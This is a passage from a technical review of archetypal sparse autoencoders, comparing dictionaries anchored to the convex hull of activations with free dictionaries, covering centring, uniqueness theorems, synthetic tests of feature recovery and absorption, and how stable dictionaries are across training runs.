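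Take the three activations from the tree and sidewalk example, P = (1, 3), Q = (3, 1) and R = (3, 3), where the first entry is the amount of tree and the second the amount of sidewalk. If the codes are those true amounts, u and v are both 19 and c is 15. The formula gives

d₁ = 0.31 Q + 0.09 R − 0.19 P = (1, 0)

which is pure tree. P is mostly sidewalk, so subtracting some of it cancels the sidewalk in Q and R. A convex combination can't do this, because none of its weights may be negative.

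Ding and colleagues encounter this difference when they start convex NMF from a finished semi-NMF solution. They compute the signed weights, set the negative ones to zero and add a small positive constant before continuing. In the example, setting the −0.19 weight to zero without adding the constant gives the direction (1.19, 0.57), which is 26 degrees from pure tree. Further optimization can reduce that angle, but no average of the three points is closer to pure tree than Q, which is 18 degrees away.

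If two features are never active together, c is zero and the subtraction disappears. Apart from its length, the best free atom is then a weighted average of the activations that use it, so an anchored dictionary can contain it too. K-means is the extreme case, where each activation uses only one atom. Any loss from anchoring therefore comes from features that overlap.

The formula also changes how one should think about drift. At the best free dictionary, the pull towards the data, ZᵀA, equals ZᵀZD, the part of the training step that Fel and colleagues suspect of causing drift, and this second part is what performs the subtraction. For fixed codes with an invertible ZᵀZ there is only one best dictionary, so a random start can have a lasting effect only through the codes. (In a real SAE there is an exception for atoms that are never active. They receive no updates from the reconstruction error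 and can stay wherever they started.)

### Centring lets subtraction back in

Subtracting the average activation from every activation before training also changes which directions a convex hull can reach.

Suppose the data consists of two activations, (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10). They share a large third component, and each has a small component of its own. We want an atom for the part specific to the first activation, the direction (1, 0, 0). If atoms must lie in the convex hull of the data, each one is a weighted average of the two activations, (t, 1 − t, 10) with t between 0 and 1. Every such atom consists mostly of the shared component, so its cosine with (1, 0, 0) is at most 1/√101, or about 0.10, which it reaches at t = 1.

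The average of the two activations is (0.5, 0.5, 10), and subtracting it removes the shared part completely.

| | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| First activation | (1, 0, 10) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| Second activation | (0, 1, 10) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Cosine between them | 0.99 | −1 |
| Best cosine of a hull atom with (1, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Two activations that pointed in nearly the same direction now point in opposite directions. The hull constraint has not changed, but the best atom is now far closer to the specific direction.

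The centred atom's cosine with (1, 0, 0) reaches only 0.707 because the two specific parts never vary separately in these data. Whenever one is present the other is absent, so the data show only the difference between them. A free dictionary would hardly do better, since the best signed combination of the two original activations has a cosine of 0.709 with that direction.

Adding a third activation that contains only the shared part, (0, 0, 10), allows a hull atom to match the specific direction exactly if the data are centred. Without centring, the best hull atom still has a cosine of 0.10 with that direction. After centring, two thirds of the first activation plus one third of the second gives (1/3, 0, 0), which points in the specific direction even though neither activation does.

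The general argument is short. Centred activations add up to zero. Take any vector x in their span, so that x = Σ cᵢaᵢ, where some of the weights cᵢ may be negative. Adding the same number t to every weight leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ (cᵢ + t)aᵢ = x + t Σ aᵢ = x

If t is large enough, all the weights are positive. Dividing them by their total turns the sum into a convex combination, which is a shorter vector in the direction of x. So after centring, zero lies inside the hull, and the hull contains an atom in every direction the data span. The hull limits only the length of the atoms, and larger weights in the codes can offset this.

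A centred atom is an average of the original activations minus their overall mean. Subtracting this one fixed vector is enough to reach every direction in the span. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the best free dictionary for a decoder with its own offset, and its atoms are also signed sums of centred activations. For a single on-or-off feature with no penalty on the weights, the atom amounts to the average activation when the feature is on minus the average when it is off.

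This matters for the archetypal SAE because Fel and colleagues standardize each entry of the activations, which gives it a mean of zero. The argument also applies to k-means centres, because they average to zero when weighted by cluster size. If the 32,000 centres span all 768 dimensions, the strict method therefore rules out no direction on DINOv2. The second half of E.1 also becomes trivial, because the conic hull is the whole space.

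An idealized case shows roughly how far such an atom could be from the data. Suppose the data are 32,000 points, each with 768 independent entries drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The points have a length of about 28. In a direction chosen beforehand, the hull extends at most about 4 units from the origin, so an atom in that direction has to be short to lie in the hull. Such an atom is in the hull even though its cosine with the nearest point is only about 0.14.

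RA-SAE's atoms end up near the data in practice, with a measured OOD score of 0.06, but the hull alone can't explain why. A likelier explanation is that every atom starts at a cluster average and training doesn't move it far. Reaching a direction far from the data would take a precise mixture of many centres that nearly cancel, and the training objective may do little to favour one.

A larger dictionary also shows a sign of this geometry. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 32,000 atoms on DINOv2 under the hull constraint, with 128,000 k-means centres as reference points, and found pairs of atoms with a cosine close to −1. A convex hull that contains two exactly opposite atoms must also contain the origin, because the origin lies on the line between them. The pairs they found aren't exactly opposite, but they are what one would expect from a hull that surrounds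 the origin.

Opposite pairs of atoms can be optimal rather than a defect. Dorrell derives the best dictionary for data that vary along a single line, with non-negative codes and a small penalty on the size of the weights. If more than half of the data are at the minimum value, one atom is enough. Otherwise the best solution has two atoms pointing in opposite directions, one for values above the median and one for values below it. Brightness, for example, is rarely at its minimum, so it would get one atom for bright and one for dark.

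### Real activations outside the hull

Besides containing too much, the hull leaves out a great deal, including most activations the model has yet to produce.

In 1988, Bárány and Füredi proved a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly lies inside the convex hull of N earlier points if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside it if N is below. For 768 dimensions, the threshold is about 5 × 10¹¹² points. The 250 million activations that DINOv2 produces on ImageNet would be enough for about 68 dimensions.

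Real activations are not spread evenly through a ball, but their structure makes new points more likely to fall inside the hull only if it lowers the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. A simple but curved structure doesn't help. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) tested this in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. With artificial data on a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions, new points were still usually outside the hull. With data in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding further dimensions around it didn't change how often new points fell inside.

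They also took the 512-entry activations of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and kept a few entries chosen at random. With 10 entries, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. That share dropped to 26% with 20 entries and 1% with 30. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space, but describes its extent as limited.

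The next real activation, used as an atom, would almost certainly fall outside the hull of past activations and break the strict constraint, while the average of a hundred unrelated activations would satisfy it. Lying outside the hull is therefore not evidence that a vector is unrealistic. Distance or angle to the nearest activations would measure realism better than hull membership.

Falling outside the convex hull of the data need not prevent a new activation from being reconstructed. If the data are centred, the activation is still inside the conic hull, because the codes can stretch atoms to any length. Uncentred data can pose a more serious problem. If all activations lie on one side of the origin, a slice through their cone is a convex hull with only one dimension fewer, so a new activation will often fall outside the cone too. No archetypal dictionary could then reproduce it exactly,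 even using every atom. The size of the error depends on how far outside the cone the activation lies, which these results don't determine.

### When there is only one right dictionary

Some theorems give conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data, and these conditions are quite different for anchored and free dictionaries. Proposition E.2 is not one of these theorems, and it doesn't show that two runs must agree.

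Javadi and Montanari note that moving one archetype directly away from another never worsens the fit, so many sets of archetypes can reproduce the same data. Some condition is therefore needed to choose among them. Requiring archetypes to lie in the hull of the data limits how far they can move. This is clearest for separable data, where every archetype is also a data point and the archetypes are the corners of the hull. A corner can't be an average of other points in the hull, so any exact solution has to include it.

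For a neural network, separability would mean that every feature sometimes occurs alone. To show what happens when separability fails, Javadi and Montanari generated 250 artificial mixtures from the infrared spectra of caffeine, sucrose, lactose and trioctanoin, with at least two of the four in every mixture. An ordinary NMF algorithm reproduced the mixtures almost perfectly but got the four spectra wrong. An algorithm that assumed separability also got them wrong, because it looked for pure samples and there were none.

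Their own theorem replaces separability with a weaker condition. The true set of archetypes must be closer to the data than any other set whose hull contains the data, by a margin that grows with the other set's distance from the true one. A number α between 0 and 1 measures this margin, and separable data have α = 1. If the noise is small enough, the estimated archetypes are close to the true ones, with a total squared error proportional to the squared noise.

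However, the theorem doesn't apply to these dictionaries. It requires the hull of the data to contain a ball whose dimension is one less than the number of archetypes. In 768 dimensions this permits at most 769 archetypes, whereas Fel and colleagues' default for DINOv2 is 3,840 atoms. Even with 769 archetypes, the theorem would allow noise of only about 1/640,000 of the ball's radius, and less if α is below 1. It also assumes that codes sum to one.

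Archetypal SAEs drop that last assumption, so centring causes a problem for them that it doesn't cause for archetypal analysis proper. If codes can have any size, the edges of the cone identify the atoms, rather than the corners of the hull. In the example with (1, 0, 10), (0, 1, 10) and (0, 0, 10), the cone has three edges, one through each activation, so an exact anchored dictionary with three atoms must use those three directions. After centring, the three points surround the origin in a plane. Any three directions in that plane that surround the origin can now reproduce the points exactly, and a shortened version of each is in the hull. Centring makes the specific direction available, but leaves no reason to choose one such set of atoms over another.

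Sparsity can supply another reason, and for that the atoms don't have to be anchored. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) suppose that every data point is a sum of at most k out of m true features, plus some noise. Their main result needs three things:

- Different sparse codes must give different data points. (This is called the spark condition, and the theorem can make do with a somewhat weaker version.)
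- The features must occur in sufficiently varied combinations. In particular, no feature may have a companion that is present in every combination it belongs to.
- There must be enough data for each combination.

Any dictionary of the right size that closely reproduces the data with k atoms at a time then recovers the true features, up to order and scale, with an error proportional to the noise. The theorem does not restrict where the learned atoms lie. Almost every dictionary meets the spark condition if the data have at least 2k dimensions. For k = 8 that is 16 dimensions, and DINOv2 has 768.

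The amount of data is the difficulty. The number of points that Garfinkle and Hillar show to be sufficient is

N = m(k − 1) × C(m, k) + m

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. With 10 features and 2 active at a time, 460 points are enough. With 3,840 features and 8 active, the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁸. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer points may do, but it means that the theorem doesn't certify any dictionary that researchers have trained on a large model.

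The true number of features is also unknown. If the learned dictionary has more atoms than there are features, the theorem still guarantees some of them, but each surplus atom reduces the guaranteed number by r − 1, where r is the number of combinations each feature takes part in. The result also applies only to dictionaries that fit the data well enough, and training may not produce one.

The requirement about companions probably fails for many features of real networks. Every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" feature that occurs only alongside a "dog" feature violates it. Using a different argument, Dorrell similarly concludes that when dictionary learning penalizes the total size of the weights, the best dictionary never contains a feature that turns on only while another is active. Instead of such a pair, it contains features that are never active together, such as one for labradors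 and one for all other dogs. This replacement is one explanation of what SAE researchers call feature absorption.

Dorrell checked this condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. None of the 14 million pairs of features violated it on the kind of text used in training, but violations appeared when the SAE processed French, German or computer code. This suggests that the theory describes trained SAEs reasonably well, even though it assumes a perfect encoder.

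This narrows the disagreement over whether atoms should be free or anchored. Mutually exclusive features need no subtraction, so where a free dictionary has turned a hierarchy into exclusive categories, its atoms are already close to averages of activations. A "labrador" atom in such a dictionary contains the general dog direction plus whatever is specific to labradors, just as an average of labrador activations would.

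When two atoms with different directions are active for one data point, a single atom pointing straight at that point would reconstruct it equally well with less total weight. The penalty therefore favours the single atom if the dictionary is wide enough. Dorrell shows that, in the limit of increasing width, there is an optimal dictionary in which every data point uses one atom that points at it from the decoder's offset. Points in the same direction from the offset can share an atom. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 atoms on points arranged in a cross, only four were ever active, one for each arm.

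A sufficiently wide free dictionary can thus become an anchored one without any constraint, with atoms that point at individual activations. But the argument depends on the penalty, and a TopK SAE has none. It limits the number of active atoms but not the size of their weights, so replacing two atoms with one has no benefit as long as both fit within the limit.

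## Tests where the right features are known

A direct way to check a dictionary is to train it on data whose true features are known and see whether it finds them. Fel and colleagues devised two such tests for archetypal SAEs. One uses collages of objects, and the other treats the class weights of image classifiers as the correct features. The archetypal SAEs mostly did far better than an unconstrained SAE on both tests, but neither test shows that the constraint itself was the cause.

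### Collages of four objects

For the first test, Fel and colleagues used the image generator Midjourney to make pictures of objects in twelve sets, such as gems, birds and books, with 9 to 20 objects per set. For each set, a program arranged the pictures into 4,000 collages, each showing four different objects, and half the collages were used for training and half for testing. A vision model turned each collage into a single activation, and each method learned a dictionary with exactly as many atoms as the set had objects.

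Ideally, each object has its own atom. For each object, Fel and colleagues find the single atom and threshold that best predict whether the object is in an image, counting it as present when the atom's weight exceeds the threshold. The score is the share of images for which this prediction is right, averaged over objects and sets.

| Method | Atoms | DINOv2 | ResNet | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
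| k-means | Anchored | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Convex NMF | Anchored | 0.765 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.763 |
| Semi-NMF | Free | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.842 |
| TopK SAE | Free | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| A-SAE | Anchored | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| RA-SAE | Nearly anchored | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.959 |

A-SAE beat the TopK SAE on all twelve sets with all four vision models. The gap is larger than it looks, because a score of 0.77 is close to what a method would get by always answering "absent". If a set has c objects and each image shows four of them, a given object is absent from a fraction 1 − 4/c of the images. Always answering "absent" scores 0.56 with 9 objects, 0.75 with 16 and 0.80 with 20. Any method can get at least this score, because the threshold can be set to the atom's highest weight, which no image exceeds.

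Fel and colleagues don't list the number of objects in each set, but the k-means scores suggest that most sets may have 16 or 20. On DINOv2, seven of the twelve scores are between 0.767 and 0.779, just above the floor for 16 objects, and three are about 0.81, just above the floor for 20. With 16 objects, always answering "absent" is wrong 25% of the time. The TopK SAE's score of 0.814 means it is wrong 19% of the time, and A-SAE's 0.948 means it is wrong 5% of the time.

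Anchoring alone can't explain this result, because the two lowest-scoring methods in the table are anchored too. K-means's low score can be explained by its code, which names only one atom per image even though each image has four objects. Convex NMF can use several atoms at once and still did no better. It differs from semi-NMF mainly in requiring atoms to be averages of activations, and it scored 0.065 lower on DINOv2. But adding nearly the same requirement to a TopK SAE raised the score by 0.135.

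The starting positions of the atoms may also explain some of the difference between A-SAE and the TopK SAE. In the published code, every A-SAE atom starts on a reference point, whereas free atoms usually start at random. That could matter a lot with only 9 to 20 atoms and 2,000 training images, because few other atoms can make up for a badly placed one. A-SAE also adjusts averaging weights rather than the entries of the atoms, so training takes a different path even towards a dictionary that both methods can represent.

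The sparsity setting may also matter. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, reports that a free TopK SAE recovered the features well on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. In those experiments, k always matched the true number of active features. For the collages, k would have to be four to match, but Fel and colleagues don't state the k they used for this test or the number of reference points. The most useful control would be a free TopK SAE that uses the same k as A-SAE and starts from the same reference points.

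The collages are also an easy case for averaging. Suppose an activation is the sum of four object vectors, drawn from 16 that are all at right angles to each other. The average of all images that show a ruby contains the whole ruby vector plus 0.2 of each of the other 15, so its cosine with the pure ruby direction is 0.79. The average over all images contains 0.25 of every object. Subtracting it leaves 0.75 of ruby and −0.05 of each other object, which raises the cosine to 0.97. With centred data, which Fel and colleagues use in their main experiments, the constraint therefore rules out almost nothing that a dictionary would need. Anchoring should do the most harm when an object always appears with the same companion, and the collages don't test that case.

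### Class weights as an answer key

The second test uses directions that a real model is known to use. The last layer of an image classifier has one weight vector per class. It multiplies the activation by each vector, adds an offset and picks the class with the highest result. Fel and colleagues call the average similarity between these vectors and their best-matching atoms the plausibility score. These are the results for ConvNeXt:

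| Number of atoms | TopK SAE | A-SAE | RA-SAE, delta 0.1 | RA-SAE, delta 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.168 | 0.217 | 0.127 | 0.117 |
| About 2,000 | 0.167 | 0.360 | 0.211 | 0.212 |
| About 8,000 | 0.168 | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.434 |
| About 32,000 | 0.168 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.558 |

The best match among 512 random directions in ConvNeXt's 2,048 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.07, and among 32,000 about 0.09. The free SAE does better than that, but it gains nothing from having 64 times as many atoms. On ResNet, a free SAE with 32,000 atoms reached 0.31, compared with 0.61 for A-SAE and 0.62 for RA-SAE with a delta of 1.0. On ViT, the corresponding scores were 0.29, 0.37 and 0.50.

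On ConvNeXt, the loosest setting of delta performs worst in the smallest dictionary and best in the largest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the benefit comes from staying close to the data. Fel and colleagues conclude that RA-SAE aligns much better with the classifier than a TopK SAE, which is true for large dictionaries but not for the smallest ones on ConvNeXt.

There is also reason to expect anchored atoms to do well on this test whether or not they are better features. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets, including ImageNet, and kept training them long after they stopped making errors on the training images. The activations of each class gathered around their average, and the class weights, up to a common scale, approached the class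 averages minus the overall average.

If this held exactly, every class weight would be an average of centred activations, and an anchored dictionary with one atom per class could get a perfect score. K-means centres might come close before any training if some clusters consisted mostly of one class. A plain k-means dictionary would therefore be an important baseline, but Fel and colleagues compare archetypal SAEs only with the TopK SAE in this test.

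Neural collapse is often incomplete. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, argue that standard training rarely reaches it because the network can keep lowering its loss by making weights and activations longer without improving their directions. Collapse also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight updates. In about 3,900 training runs on small networks and datasets, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, found that collapse emerged with SGD and Adam but not with AdamW.

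Incomplete collapse could still favour anchored atoms. Zhao and colleagues measure the distance between the matrix of class weights and the matrix of centred class averages, after scaling both to length one. In one set of runs the distance was 0.35 with SGD and 0.78 with AdamW, which correspond to overall cosines of 0.94 and 0.70. Even the runs that failed to collapse therefore had class weights much closer to class averages than ConvNeXt's class weights typically were to a free atom.

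Evidence from larger classifiers agrees but doesn't show how close the match is. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023), which covers ImageNet models, reports that activations from familiar kinds of images lie closer to the predicted class's weight vector than activations from unfamiliar kinds do. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) reports that class weights also work as prototypes, so one can classify an image by choosing the class whose weight vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's activation. Among Fel and colleagues' three classifiers, the strict A-SAE scores highest on ResNet, a type of network in which Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse.

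A good dictionary could also score badly. Class weights determine how the last layer converts an activation into class scores, while atoms are supposed to be the components of the activation. If the network recognizes a rabbit by its ears, fur and paws, a good dictionary might have an atom for each, and none of them would need to point along the rabbit weight. The plausibility score favors a dictionary with an atom for whole rabbits. The score does show that archetypal dictionaries contain directions close to ones the model uses, which reconstruction error can't show, but class averages might be just as close.

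### Would anchoring prevent feature absorption?

Constructed data helps clearly explain a known failure of free SAEs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named it feature absorption, in which the atom for a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. For the word "short", a clean dictionary would use two atoms, "starts with S" and "short". An SAE can use only one by adding the S direction to the "short" atom and leaving the "starts with S" atom at zero for that word. The reconstruction is just as good, but the general atom now misses a word that its label covers.

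Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four atoms recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the SAE learned one atom for feature 0 that did not activate when feature 1 was present, and another that pointed along the sum of the two features.

Chanin and colleagues then found the same pattern in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one atom responded to most words starting with S but not to "short". The atom for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S direction, about a fifth of the main atom's, but it was about five times as active on that word, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Removing this atom strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues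 first took the S direction out of the atom, removing the rest had no significant effect.

The hull constraint does not prevent absorption. In the four-feature example, the absorbed atom, feature 0 plus feature 1, is itself an observed activation, so an anchored dictionary can contain it exactly. Without centring, the dictionary cannot contain the clean atom for feature 1, because feature 1 never occurs without feature 0 and every average of activations is at least 45 degrees away from it. Centring makes the clean atom available again, but representing both features together still takes two active atoms instead of one absorbed atom.

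Another change to SAEs, training a series of nested dictionaries, does seem to help. In these Matryoshka SAEs, the first few atoms have to reconstruct the activations without the rest, which encourages them to stay general. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs on real language models, Matryoshka SAEs got the best absorption scores without any constraint on where their atoms could point.

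### HiPACE and the merging of families

*HiPACE*, from September 2026, is the only study that makes a prediction about absorption in archetypal SAEs. Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that the members of a family (apple, banana and pear) lose their own atoms and share a single "fruit" atom. They acknowledge that this differs from Chanin and colleagues' meaning, which is nearly the opposite, so evidence about one kind of absorption doesn't apply to the other.

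Their artificial data have a family of K members. Member i is the vector

uᵢ = v + αrᵢ

where v is the shared direction and rᵢ is the member's own remainder. All of these directions have length one and are at right angles, and α sets how distinctive the members are. Each member is active with the same probability, independently of the others, and the activation is the sum of the active members.

Suppose k members are active and the SAE pays a price λ for every atom it uses, on top of the squared error. With one atom per member, the error is zero and the total cost is λk. With only the parent atom v, the SAE loses all the remainders, and the cost is α²k + λ. The parent is cheaper if

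λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two active members and α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues compared the two costs sample by sample for 30 combinations of K and α, and the switch always came within 15% of the predicted point. The TopK SAEs they trained on a smaller grid matched the prediction less precisely, agreeing in 12 of 16 cases.

For archetypal SAEs, the contamination that they assume, from the remainders of other members, adds an error of α²k²/K. The threshold then falls to

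λ > α²k(1 − k/K) / (k − 1)

In a family of eight, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.375, so an anchored dictionary would merge the family under a weaker pressure for sparsity. The assumption behind this heuristic fails whenever a member occurs alone, which is common in Zhang and colleagues' data. With eight members each active 30% of the time, about 20% of samples contain exactly one member, and each member appears alone about 500 times in 20,000 samples. Zhang and colleagues expect the largest shift in small families, where single-member samples are most common.

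The lower threshold also applies to free dictionaries, because it can be derived without assuming any contamination. The average of all K members is a better single atom for the family than the shared direction v, because it includes a little of every remainder. Used with weight k, the average leaves an error of α²k(1 − k/K) instead of α²k, and comparing its loss with that of exact member atoms gives the formula above. A free SAE can learn this average as easily as an anchored one, so the formula gives no reason to expect more merging from anchored dictionaries.

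Zhang and colleagues also report that archetypal SAEs collapsed on activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model. For each word in a family, they found the atom with the largest weight, then measured the fraction of words that shared the most common top atom. The archetypal SAEs scored 1, meaning that every word had the same top atom.

This result appears only in a figure caption and an appendix remark. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of reference points, delta, the length of training or whether they centred the activations. All of the paper's experiments took less than two hours on one graphics processor. Its main results on Pythia come from public TopK SAEs, which are free dictionaries. Centring could decide the result, because if Pythia's activations share a large common component, averages of them all point in nearly the same direction. One atom could then win for every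 word in the language, and the score would be 1 for every family even though no atom had learned a family.

The measure itself has problems. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a prediction that it would fall as their threshold rose, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the correlation for free SAEs was +0.41. They traced much of the discrepancy to family size, since one atom often wins by chance in a small family. Chance can't explain a score of 1 in families of four to ten words, so something did go wrong with these archetypal SAEs. The cause may have been the constraint or a poor choice of settings.

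### How far constructed data can go

The collages and the fruit families are small and simple. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a harder test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at once. Some tend to occur together, and 10,880 are arranged in trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it as a lower-bound test because the data really are sparse sums of fixed directions, so a method that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model.

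The best type of SAE, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.88 at detecting the true features. Simple classifiers trained on the right answers reached 0.97. Another type of SAE, matching pursuit, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include archetypal SAEs in their benchmark, although their data would test anchoring much harder than the collages do. If a feature occurs independently of the rest, averaging all activations in which it is active and subtracting the overall average leaves only that feature. For a feature at the bottom of a four-level tree, the result also includes its three ancestors, and if all four are about equally strong, its cosine with the feature's true direction is only about 0.5. An archetypal SAE could do better by choosing a better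 mix of its reference points, and the benchmark would measure whether it does.

Rankings depend on the set-up even when the right features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on the same benchmark, with its own settings and a somewhat different measure of recovery. TopK came first, with an average best-match cosine of 0.83 at k = 100, and Matryoshka came last, with 0.38. A comparison between archetypal SAEs and a single type of free SAE, like the one on class weights, could be just as sensitive to such choices.

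The larger limitation is that the case for or against anchoring depends on how features combine, and whoever builds the data decides that. Pure samples are plentiful in a small HiPACE family and practically absent in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, or the right amount of correlation and hierarchy, for a real language model, and that some of a model's concepts may not be single directions.

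Constructed data can also expose bad measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked scores from SAEBench against the true quality of SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. One score measures how well removing atoms removes a spurious association. When many atoms were removed at once, better SAEs got worse scores. Chanin couldn't check two other scores. One uses a language model to label atoms, but artificial features have no names. The other measures whether changing atoms changes a language model's answers, but the artificial activations don't come from a language model.

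## Whether retraining gives the same dictionary

Fel and colleagues claim stability as the main advantage of archetypal SAEs. Stability is easier to measure than faithfulness because it only requires training a dictionary twice and comparing the results. In their experiments, archetypal dictionaries agreed much better across runs than free SAEs did, but the archetypal runs all started from the same atoms. Brzozowski and Chung found that free SAE runs agreed even better when they also shared a starting point, and that archetypal SAEs lost their advantage when they started randomly.

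### Comparing two dictionaries

The atoms of an SAE have no fixed order, so the first atom of one run may correspond to the thousandth atom of another. The comparison therefore begins with the cosine similarity between every atom of run A and every atom of run B. With three atoms per run, the cosines might be these:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| A2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
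| A3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The next step is to pair the atoms one to one so that the total cosine is as large as possible. A2 and B1 are the closest two atoms, but pairing them leaves A1 with B2, and the total is 2.00. Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives 2.28, the highest possible total. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every one, which would be infeasible with thousands of atoms.

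The stability score is the average cosine of the pairs, which is 0.76 in this example. Fel and colleagues use this score, except that they also count atoms pointing in opposite directions as a match. Brzozowski and Chung report the Hungarian distance, which is one minus the average, or 0.24 here.

Other researchers count the pairs whose cosine reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. By that measure, two of the three atoms recur. A method that takes less compute compares each atom of run A with its nearest neighbour in run B, even if several share the same one. The average cosine is then 0.80, because A1 and A2 can both be matched to B1.

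Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 as half the concepts surviving and the other half being new. This is roughly right for real SAEs, because most atoms either have a close counterpart in the other run or have no similar atom there. But stability is an average, so the same score could also mean that every atom has moved by 60 degrees.

### How much free dictionaries change

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched atoms between the two SAEs in each pair and, separately, matched the encoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings chose the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. For an SAE with about 131,000 atoms on the language model Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared.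 For an SAE with about 33,000 atoms on the much smaller Pythia-160m, 42% were shared.

Training more SAEs increased the share of matched atoms only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia-160m, about 35% of the atoms in a given run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The unmatched atoms were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict its activity with 86.5% accuracy. The algorithm paired it with an atom in the other run that responded to stray characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.10. An auditor with only the second dictionary would have missed the citation feature.

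Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima in the training problem, which lead different starting points to different solutions. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations but shouldn't be taken as the list of features the model uses.

*Position* argues that researchers should treat disagreement between runs as a problem to solve. If every run produces new atoms, people have to label each new set, and circuits built from them are hard to replicate. Methods such as steering or removing a feature also assume that the feature is well defined. To support using cosine similarity to measure agreement, the paper reports a test on Pythia-160m in which a language model compared the descriptions of matched atoms and rated their similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

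Agreement depends heavily on dictionary size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93% agreement for an SAE with only 15 atoms. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured dictionaries of intermediate size. All five results in the table use a cosine threshold of 0.7, but the models and the number of runs differ, so the comparison is rough.

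| Source | Model | Atoms | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93%, between pairs of runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 64%, in all three runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52%, in at least 95% of the other 95 runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160m | 32,768 | 42%, between two runs |
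| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30%, between two runs |

The share also depends on how many atoms are active for each input. The 64% on Pythia-70m is for a TopK SAE with k = 64. With k = 256, half the dimension of that model's activations, the share fell to 3%, and most atoms were hardly ever active.

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on part of the data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to the reference after only 5 million tokens, but just 2% of features matched it. After 50 million tokens, 29% matched. In two of the paper's three example pairs of matched features, both features have the same index in their dictionaries. With thousands of features, this is unlikely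 to be a coincidence, so the runs probably began from the same random weights, which would make the 2% even more striking. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features have settled, and Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

### The dispute about TopK

Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than the older ReLU type, which penalizes the total size of the weights. *Position* reports the opposite. Its TopK SAEs on Pythia-160m reached an average matched cosine of 0.80, higher than the ReLU SAEs did. (It also attributes the figure of 30% to standard SAEs, but in the 2026 version of their paper Paulo and Belrose make clear that the Llama SAEs were of the TopK type.)

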